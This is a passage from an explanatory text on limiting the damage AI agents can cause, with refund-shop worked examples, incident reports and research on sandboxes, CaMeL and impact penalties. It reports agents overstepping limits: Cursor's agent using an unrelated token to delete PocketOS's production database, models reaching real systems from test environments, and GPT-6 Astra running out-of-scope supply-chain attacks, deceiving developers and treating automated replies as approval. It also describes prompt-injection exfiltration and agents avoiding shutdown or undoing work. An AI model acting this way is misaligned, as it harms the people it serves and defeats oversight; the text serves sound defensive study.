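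American regulators also require a worst-case calculation that leaves out probability. *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999), the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for chemical distributors, has companies assume that the largest vessel of a toxic gas empties in 10 minutes. They may not argue that this is unlikely, and they need not suggest a cause. They may count dikes and other passive measures but not automatic valves or sprays. They then use the quantity released to work out how far a dangerous cloud would travel. For 20,000 pounds of sulphur dioxide at a rural site, the distance is about 11 miles.

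Under EPA's rule, the shop could count only the $9 million figure. The $648,000 figure depends on active or procedural safeguards, namely a payment service that enforces its speed limit and a person who notices and acts. A designer should therefore report the two figures separately, since a broken alarm can raise the worst case from $648,000 to $9 million.

An agent needs a stricter rule than a plant in one respect. EPA tells companies to count only a single vessel, even if a closed valve connects it to another. An agent that finds the right password can get into a connected system that was closed to it, so its worst case has to include every connected system.

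The $9 million figure may be too pessimistic to guide everyday decisions. EPA deals with the same problem by requiring alternative scenarios alongside the worst case. The shop could likewise ask what would happen if the agent misread the returns policy and approved every ticket. At $40 each, 2,000 refunds would cost $80,000 a day, $56,000 more than usual. The shop can use that figure to decide how carefully to check the agent's ordinary work, and the $9 million to judge whether a single failure could put it out of business.

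### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A company called Railway hosted the database. The founder of PocketOS and a Railway employee each published an account, and they disagree on some important points.

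The first account came from the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains and, according to Crane, had no warning that it could also delete production data.

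The agent sent Railway a single command, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's programming interface, or API, did not require confirmation. Crane said that the backups were in the same volume and were deleted with it, and that the most recent one he could recover was three months old.

Crane wrote that he had alerted Railway's chief executive on X within 10 minutes. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still paying but no longer had accounts in the restored database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

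Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and may try to please the user. As a self-report, the explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. The command is better evidence, and both companies agree on what it was.

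Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirmed that the agent had found a token on a developer's machine and that the API had carried out the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it. Anyone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to cancel, but the agent had used an older API route that lacked the delay.

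Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that every token gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, including one for a single project, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access available. He conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation supports him, since it describes tokens restricted to one environment, such as staging. But apart from permissions that users grant to outside apps, it lists tokens by the area they cover, not the operations they allow. Crane wanted a token that could only manage domains, and he seems to have been right that Railway had no simple way to provide one.

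They also disagree about the backups. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. But Crane was relying on Railway's own documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. If he was mistaken, it was because he didn't know about copies that he could neither see nor restore himself.

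Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and that it took Railway 30 minutes once its chief executive was in touch with Crane. Neither company explains in its account why the 30-minute repair happened about two days after the deletion.

Railway then changed its API so that volumes deleted through it can be recovered for 48 hours, as volumes deleted on the website already could. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change on 1 May and gave the incident as the reason. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's scope clearer.

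The new delay may not cover every way of losing the data. In *Production Data Loss*, a post on Railway's forum, the customer muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after accidentally replacing a volume. The reply indicated that the 48-hour period for deleted volumes did not apply to wiped ones. Railway also kept the warning about wiping in its guide to database backups.

### What the six steps would have found

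| Weakness | Step that would have exposed it | What PocketOS would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| A token in an unrelated file | 2. Find other credentials | The agent could use a token that nobody had given it |
| Authority over the whole account | 3. List what each credential allows | A token made for domains could delete databases |
| Backups that went with the volume | 4. Follow the chains | One command could remove the data and the visible copies |
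| Immediate deletion through the API | 5. Mark what nobody can undo | The 48-hour delay on the website did not protect the API |
| A deletion that took nine seconds | 6. Estimate detection time | Nobody could have stopped the agent in time |

The third step is easy to get wrong, because a token's purpose and its authority may differ. PocketOS would probably have written "manages domains" beside this token. To find out what a token allows, a designer has to check with the service that accepts it. Railway's documentation includes a harmless way to do this. A request for the account holder's name and email address works with an account token but not with a workspace or project token. One such request would have shown that the token was too broad.

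The designer should also list effects and look for every command that could cause each one. A map that included only "delete volume" would leave out "wipe volume", which may be more dangerous now that deletion has a delay.

The PocketOS case also shows why the maximum loss rate must measure harm, not activity. Railway limits how many requests a customer can send, to 10,000 an hour on its Pro plan, but the agent needed only one to cause the loss. When a single action can destroy everything within the agent's reach, only a smaller reach or a way to undo the action lowers the bound, and a shorter detection time doesn't.

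The map would have overstated the final loss, since it would have left out Railway's off-site copies. Overstating the loss is the better error, because a company shouldn't count on a backup unless it knows that the backup exists and how long it would take to restore.

### Where the method fails

Some harms can't be measured in dollars. If the refund agent emailed the shop's customer list to a stranger, the shop could estimate its legal costs but not the harm to a customer whose violent former partner now had her address. Putting a dollar figure on that harm would make the total look more precise than it is. EPA measures its worst case in miles to find out who might get hurt, and a designer can similarly count people or records. The bound still works in those units, but it will usually equal the total reach, because an agent can copy a customer list in seconds and nobody can undo the disclosure.

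The method also can't include a credential that nobody knows about. Programs can search files for text that looks like a password, but they may miss one in a screenshot or an old chat message. The access that a known credential gives can also change, for example when a supplier adds a function that existing tokens can use. A flaw in a service may let an agent in without a credential. The calculated reach is therefore only as complete as the search, and the designer should repeat the search whenever the agent gets a new tool. The designer can be more confident about an agent that starts in an almost empty environment, because there are fewer places to search.

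People are the hardest part to map, because an agent may persuade them to do what it can't do itself. The refund agent can't access the shop's bank account, but it can write to an accountant who can. If she makes every payment requested through the ticket system, the agent can in effect spend from that account. The agent could also promise a customer a free replacement, and the shop might have to honour the promise.

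A workable way to bound the effects of an agent's messages is to list the people who receive them and ask what each would do based on a message alone. Counting everything those people could do would make the bound uselessly large, since one of them may be the owner. If the accountant always phones a manager before paying more than $1,000, then $1,000 per message is a reasonable entry, though this assumes she still calls when she is busy and the request looks routine.

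## Limiting what an agent can reach and change

The online shop's refund agent could refund up to $9 million because its payment credential worked for every past order. The shop can reduce that amount by not connecting the agent to some systems, giving it copies to work on, narrowing its credential, enclosing it in a sandbox or capping what it can spend. These measures run roughly from strongest to weakest. Their order resembles the one Ellis recommends for plants, where removing a hazard comes first and putting a barrier around it comes near the end. The cap is last because the shop accepts some loss in advance when it sets one.

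### From no connection to a sandbox

The strongest measure is not to connect a resource. The refund agent answers customers through the ticket system, so the shop can leave the mailing service unconnected. The agent then can't send mailings, so if the shop needs to send a recall notice to 3,000 customers, an employee has to do it. The limit fails if the agent finds another way into the service, such as a key in the order database, or if someone later connects the service to save time.

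Leaving something out also saves upkeep. Ellis notes that a vessel strong enough for the highest credible pressure avoids the need for safety devices that would require maintenance for as long as the plant runs, although the thicker steel may cost too much for a large storage tank. Such choices cost least while the plant is still being designed. Likewise, a company can most easily withhold a connection from an agent before employees rely on that connection.

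An agent that doesn't need the original data can work on a copy. A programmer's agent can edit a copy of the code, and a person can check the changes before moving them to the live version. The refund agent could look up orders in a copy of the database that the shop makes each night, but by the afternoon the copy would be out of date, and the agent wouldn't know about a parcel returned that morning. Copying also doesn't protect confidentiality, because a copied customer list discloses as much as the original. And the original is safe only if the agent can't reach it. PocketOS's agent was working in a test copy when it found the token that let it delete live data.

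A refund has to move real money, so the agent can't work on a copy. The shop can limit the agent's credential instead. A small issuing service could give the agent a token that lets it refund one order, up to the order's price, and expires after 10 minutes. The service would issue the token only if the customer who placed that order had an open ticket. If each of the day's 2,000 tickets concerns one order, the agent can reach about $120,000 a day at the average price of $60.

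The shop would have to build and maintain the issuing service, and its payment company would have to accept such narrow tokens. The issuing service would become the most powerful program in the design, since it could create a token for any order. The limit works only if the agent cannot control what the service checks. If the agent could open tickets in customers' names, it could obtain a token for every order in the database.

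A sandbox encloses the agent's whole working environment. Docker, a company that sells sandboxes for coding agents, runs each agent in a small virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, files and network. All traffic leaves through a proxy, a program outside the machine that forwards requests only to approved addresses. The proxy also adds the access key to each request, so the agent never receives the key and can't copy it elsewhere. The agent can still do whatever the key allows, so the key's permissions have to be narrow too.

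A sandbox with no outside network is stricter but less convenient, because the agent can't install software or look anything up and somebody has to put everything it needs inside beforehand. Allowing access to a few addresses solves this, but data can then leave through any of them that accepts it. Docker's sandbox also lets the agent work directly on the programmer's project folder. Docker considers this acceptable because programmers can reproduce those files from source, but they can do so only for work they have already saved elsewhere.

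Sandboxes can fail because of flaws in their own software, as when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They can also fail because somebody left an opening in them.

### A fixed allowance for refunds

An allowance lets some harm through but fixes the maximum. Suppose the shop keeps its refund money in a separate account and tops the balance up to $36,000 every midnight. When the account is empty, refunds stop until the next midnight. If a fault begins one day and the shop stops the agent before the end of the next, the agent can spend at most two days' balances:

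2 × $36,000 = $72,000

That is 1/125 of the original $9 million. The shop normally owes $24,000 a day in refunds, but the whole $72,000 counts as a possible loss because it would still have to pay the customers with genuine claims.

The bound depends on how many balances the agent can empty, not directly on how many hours pass. A fault that lasts 48 hours from 6 p.m. on Monday could empty three balances, losing $108,000. One that lasts from Friday evening to Monday morning could empty four, losing $144,000. The shop could have someone check the refunds before each top-up, but then someone would have to work on Sunday or customers would have to wait.

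Companies can also limit how many changes an agent makes, for example by capping the number of records it can alter in a day. This works only if the changes are of similar size, and PocketOS's deletion was a single large change.

The allowance delays some refunds on an unusually busy day. A balance of $36,000 covers 900 average refunds, and a normal day brings 600. Suppose a batch of kettles is faulty and 1,400 customers are entitled to refunds on the same day. The agent pays 900 of them, and the other 500 wait for a total of $20,000. The next day, another 600 claims arrive and the agent pays 900 again, so 200 customers are still waiting that night. The agent clears the queue on the third day. Paying the 500 refunds delayed on the first day by hand, at three minutes each, would take an employee 25 hours.

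A larger allowance shortens the wait and raises the possible loss:

| Daily balance | Average refunds it covers | Most the agent can spend in two days | When the queue clears after 1,400 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | 600 | $48,000 | Never, if 600 new claims arrive every day |
| $36,000 | 900 | $72,000 | On the third day |
| $60,000 | 1,500 | $120,000 | The same day |

On a day like that, the shop would do better to let a named employee add $20,000 once than to raise the limit permanently. The employee must first check carefully that the kettles explain the rush of refunds, because a faulty agent would also produce a sudden rush.

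### When the text an agent reads is hostile

An outsider may still be able to steer the agent within these limits. A prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow instructions its user never intended. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts the text where the agent will read it while working, such as in a web page, an email or a support ticket.

Developers can train models to ignore such text, filter it out or mark it as untrusted. These defences generally depend on how a model has learned to behave, so they can't guarantee anything. *CapLite* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that run on small models, also tested repeating the user's request as a defence. Across eight models, 969 of 7,432 attacks (13%) still succeeded.

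CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), assumes that hostile text may deceive a model and restricts what the agent can do as a result. It builds on a proposal by Simon Willison to split the work between a privileged model, which plans, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design. In the refund agent it could work like this:

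1. The privileged model reads the shop's instruction and a description of the available tools. It doesn't read the customer's ticket.
2. It writes a short Python program that sets out every step: open the ticket, find the order number and the reason, look up the order, and pay a refund if the returns policy allows it.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the ticket and stores its text without showing it to the privileged model.
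4. The quarantined model reads the text and returns the order number and the reason. It has no tools, so it can't pay anybody.
5. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those values against a security policy. The shop's policy might allow a refund only for an order that belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket.

An instruction in the ticket to refund every order from last year would have no effect, because the program has no step for that. The hostile text might instead cause the quarantined model to return another customer's order number. The plan would be unchanged, but the policy in step 6 would block the payment. Without that policy, the payment would go through.

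CaMeL doesn't stop ordinary lies. If a customer claims that an undamaged kettle arrived broken, the program will follow the path for broken goods. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering". Untrusted text can influence which planned path the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. The shop therefore still needs the allowance.

### How well CaMeL works

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL is much more secure in these tests than marking untrusted text, repeating the request or restricting the list of tools, though it completes somewhat fewer tasks.

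A security score means little without a score for completed tasks, because an agent that runs no tools would resist every attack but be useless. *CapLite* gives an example from DRIFT, another defence that checks an agent's actions. DRIFT's original code removes the first and last characters of each tool call, assuming they are brackets. Small models often leave the brackets out, and the agent then runs no tool at all.

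*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, tested the CaMeL and DRIFT defences on AgentDojo tasks, using models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Attacks generally succeeded less than 7% of the time. Without any attack, the agents completed about 26% to 67% of the tasks, depending on the model and the defence.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a weakness when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, and another sent messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent and the database agent both kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole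 request as coming from its user, so it planned an extra step and emailed the data.

The researchers also proved that any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents with an untrusted data source has some request that exposes this flaw, provided the agents can pass results from one tool to another. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model.

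They tested all three arrangements on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Each percentage below comes from 949 attacks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With separate CaMeL agents | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
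| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that strong models no longer need it, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak. They cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested. The results for GPT-4.1 are better evidence for the design, since CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on a model that was easy to deceive.

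Even a zero in the table has a margin of error that reaches 0.4%. The researchers also ran CaMeL without any security policies, so the figures don't measure how well policies prevent misuse of data within a valid plan. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter can label a value as trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition. Multi-CaMeL inherits this gap, so its guarantee holds only when the interpreter tracks data correctly.

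### The Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) the previous December. The newspaper's unnamed sources, quoted in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder, the report's explanation was that the agent had an operator's permissions and nobody else had to approve the change.

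Amazon replied the day after the report that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. Amazon said a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool or manual action. It also rejected the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

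Both accounts describe permissions that were too broad, but they disagree about whether the AI matters to the explanation. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". As TechTarget points out, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same service, but the public accounts don't show whether a person would have done so to fix the same problem.

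A role that could not delete the live service would have prevented the outage whoever made the mistake, so a designer doesn't need to settle who made it. In March, Fortune (2026) reported Amazon's explanation of a wider series of incidents, only one of which involved AI, according to the company. Amazon said its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have, which describes a failure to limit effects.

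After the December outage, Amazon added a procedural safeguard, requiring a second person to review access to production. Docker recommends giving the agent its own identity, with fewer permissions than the engineer who starts it. Docker sells a sandbox, but this advice doesn't depend on using it. In a case like Amazon's, the agent would get a read-only credential, so it could investigate the fault and propose a repair but not carry it out. The drawback is that an engineer has to apply every repair, including the harmless ones.

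### Test environments that were open to the internet

Amazon's limit was too wide, but several of Anthropic's safety tests had no limit at all, and nobody knew. Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills in exercises where a model must find a piece of secret text on a simulated network. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

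The boundary was supposed to keep everything the models did inside the simulation, but it was missing because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. Irregular's machines had a live internet connection that neither company knew about, so the models could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier.

Anthropic had also told the models that they had no internet access, which made the mistake more dangerous because the models took real systems for part of the exercise. The newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but the oldest carried on after reaching the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to compare the models properly, but they do show that a designer shouldn't count on an agent to notice a missing boundary.

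Anthropic did not find these incidents until late July, although the earliest happened in April. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth incident, which happened in January and came to light only in August.

Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A designer can automate part of this with a small program inside the sandbox that tries to contact several outside addresses by each known route. The agent starts only if every attempt fails. The program should run again after any change to the network. It can miss a route that nobody thought of, but it would catch a connection that is simply open.

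These findings come from Anthropic's review of its own tests. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model also took unauthorised actions online in a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, but the testers there had deliberately given it internet access. Checking for accidental openings would not have helped in that case.

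### What narrow access costs

CaMeL is one of the few strict limits whose effect on task completion has been measured. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran agents on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop averaged 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average across the five models, and by less than one further point for those two.

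Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step if it discovers halfway through that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can't unless its program already allows for it. A strict plan can produce wrong answers as well as unfinished work. In some tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the agent above it carried on without noticing.

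If a loss of 13.4 points carried over to the refund agent, employees would handle about 268 more of its 2,000 daily tickets. The real figure might be much lower, because refund requests tend to follow a pattern that developers can program in advance. Agents that investigate unfamiliar faults would probably lose more.

Limiting an agent's ability to change data may hinder it less than limiting its planning. An Amazon team uses an agent to diagnose faults in the service that runs Kiro. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. In one case the agent diagnosed a fault in under 14 minutes and left the engineer on call to decide what to do. These are the team's own figures, and the agent's job is mainly to look things up.

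The refund agent may follow a similar pattern. If it makes 10 tool calls per ticket, its 600 refunds are 3% of its 20,000 daily calls, but all $9 million of possible refunds depends on them. The shop can restrict refund calls heavily without limiting most of the agent's work.

Reads can cause harm, although Somarouthu describes them as safe and reversible. An agent that can read a customer's address can also disclose it, and each ticket it reads may contain hostile instructions. The shop could hide addresses from the agent, but then the agent couldn't tell a customer where her replacement kettle was sent.

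## Training an agent to keep its own effects small

The shop's refund agent must be able to pay refunds, so even the narrowest useful credential lets it pay some that a careful employee would refuse. Designers can also train the agent to prefer actions that change little. Researchers worked out formulas for this in the late 2010s, mostly for robots in tiny simulated worlds.

### The robot and the vase

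*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and knocking it over doesn't reduce the reward. The designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list everything it might damage.

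Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change to the environment in general. Knocking over furniture is bad for almost any task, so one penalty might serve many robots. But "change" is hard to define. If the penalty covers every difference from the starting state, the robot will resist changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the robot with one that does nothing, but doing nothing can also cause harm, for example if the robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

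### Formulas for impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had in mind a very powerful AI with a simple goal, such as filtering spam, which it might achieve by shutting down the internet. They proposed that it should maximise:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts against success. The designer caps u so that no amount of success can outweigh an unlimited impact.

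To define R, they compare the world where someone switches the AI on (X) with the world where nobody ever does (¬X). Designers would describe each world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. If V is one possible set of values for all those facts, then:

R = the largest value, over every V, of |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|

R is the largest change in the probability of any one description caused by switching on the AI. If a description is 20% likely without the AI and 23% likely with it, and no other probability changes by more, R is 0.03. The individual facts don't have to matter to anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

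Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned impact into something a program could calculate in a small world. At each step the agent receives:

task reward − β × d(s, s′)

The state s is where the agent's action has led, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far apart they are, and β is the weight of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of options:

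d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Breaking a vase raises d because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

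penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises:

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

In this formula R is the reward for the real task, λ is the weight of the penalty, and scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a share of what the agent could otherwise achieve. The designer doesn't have to choose the other goals well. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, so damage like this usually raises the penalty even when the goals are random.

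### A penalty that changes the route

Suppose a robot moves one square at a time on this grid:

| Start | Vase | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Floor | Floor |

The robot earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each move. It breaks the vase if it enters the vase's square. The straight route goes through that square, takes 2 moves and earns 8 points. The route around the vase takes 4 moves and earns 6, so without a further penalty the robot takes the straight route and breaks the vase.

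To apply relative reachability, count the states. While the vase is whole, the robot can be on any of 5 squares. Once it is broken, the robot can be on any of 6. That makes 11 states. A robot that hasn't broken the vase can still reach all 11, and a robot that has can reach only 6. Breaking the vase therefore gives d = 5/11, or about 0.45, compared with standing still for that step. No move on the way round closes off anything, so d stays at 0. With β = 10, the totals are:

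| Route | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Around the vase | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The robot now goes round. With β = 4, the penalty would be only 1.8, so the straight route would earn 6.2 and the robot would break the vase. It would also break the vase at β = 10 if a wall blocked the way round, because the straight route would still earn 3.5 points and staying put earns zero. A designer may want that. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. But it means the penalty discourages side effects but doesn't rule them out.

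### The first experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested their measure on a grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds. In this grid, a box blocks the robot's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. A robot with no penalty took the short route. So did a robot penalized only for being unable to return to the exact baseline state, because moving the box in either direction made returning impossible and incurred the maximum penalty. With relative reachability or AUP, the robot took the longer route.

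Turner and colleagues used five grids. AUP agents that planned ahead got the best outcome in all of them:

| What the agent should not do | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP with planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bump into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disable its own off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescue a vase, then put it back to break | Passed | Failed | Passed |
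| Block a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The researchers gave AUP 30 random goals by default, but five were enough in the crate grid. They expected relative reachability to pass every test too if it used the same baseline and also penalised gains in ability, so the differences in the table reflect these design choices more than the two basic ideas.

These results come from very simple worlds. The agents had five possible actions, and the planning agents had a perfect model of what each action would do. An AUP agent that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test. Krakovna and colleagues say their exact measure is impractical in anything more complex than a grid, because it requires computing how reachable every state is from every other.

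### Failures and repairs

Most of the known failures come from the choice of baseline. In one of Krakovna's grids, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the robot took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change. A refund agent with the same penalty and baseline would have a reason to stop employees from correcting old orders.

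Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted removes that incentive but gives the agent a new one, to undo its own work. In a second grid, the robot earned its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. It collected the reward, then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. Likewise, a refund agent might pay a customer, get credit for closing the ticket and then cancel the payment.

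The fix is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step alone. The agent is then penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it. This comparison can miss delayed harm, such as putting a vase on a belt that will drop it two steps later, so both research teams simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing afterwards. The baseline still fails when doing nothing is itself harmful. On a winding road, a car whose driving agent does nothing will crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee while driving. Following the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

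Relative reachability does not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, because it penalises only lost options and avoiding shutdown loses none. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains in what the agent can achieve as well as losses, so its planning agents did not interfere with the off-switch. But AUP also discourages changes people would welcome.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses another loophole in its review of the field. Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent itself could still do. If the agent hands the job to a helper, the helper can change a great deal while the first agent's own options hardly change. A measure that compares whole worlds avoids this flaw because it counts changes made by any agent, but it again requires predicting billions of facts.

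Armstrong and Levinstein also warned that many AIs that each have a small impact could together have a large one. They suggested making each AI indifferent to the others, and called this a patch. They also saw a risk in choosing the weight μ. A designer might start with μ so high that the AI does nothing and lower it gradually, but the AI could go from doing nothing to acting dangerously in a single step.

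### How well current agents keep to their tasks

A language-model agent that works with email and databases has too many possible states for these calculations. Recent tests therefore check whether the agent did anything its user had not authorised, not how much it changed. An agent could pass after issuing an authorised $5,000 refund but fail for sending a one-line email to the wrong person.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a trap. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent finished the task but also took an unauthorised action. The violation rate was highest for unclear requests, at 38.8%, and averaged 8.4% for the other traps. Among models that completed similar numbers of tasks, violation rates differed by a factor of 4.7. The traps make these rates higher than a company should expect in ordinary work, but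 the differences between models are useful to a buyer because a success score would not show them.

*ScopeBench* (2026) ran 30 tasks with and without limits on what the agent was allowed to touch. Automatic checks found violations in 4.4–32.2% of the limited runs, depending on the model. A judge with the full context of each run found 331 more, which raised the range to 13.3–65.6%. The benchmark is a pilot confined to web tasks, but the size of the increase suggests that automatic checks alone miss many violations.

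The wording of a prompt can matter a great deal. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios with harmless, authorised tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took unrequested actions in 0.0% of cases when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. The survey suggests that the agent was responding to a familiar kind of sentence rather than working out the limits from the task. Stating the limits takes little effort and is evidently worthwhile, but a user has to think of them first.

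### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, depend heavily on who designed the test. OpenAI based one test on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would exceed its limits when a task was difficult or impossible. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026), the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded its limits 48% of the time without additional safeguards, and Astra never did.

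The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite order in an evaluation published on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Such an attack slips malicious code into software that other people use. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

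AISI ran the test on a pre-release version in a simulation, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model had also been given a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission. AISI then tightened the instructions to allow work only on a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

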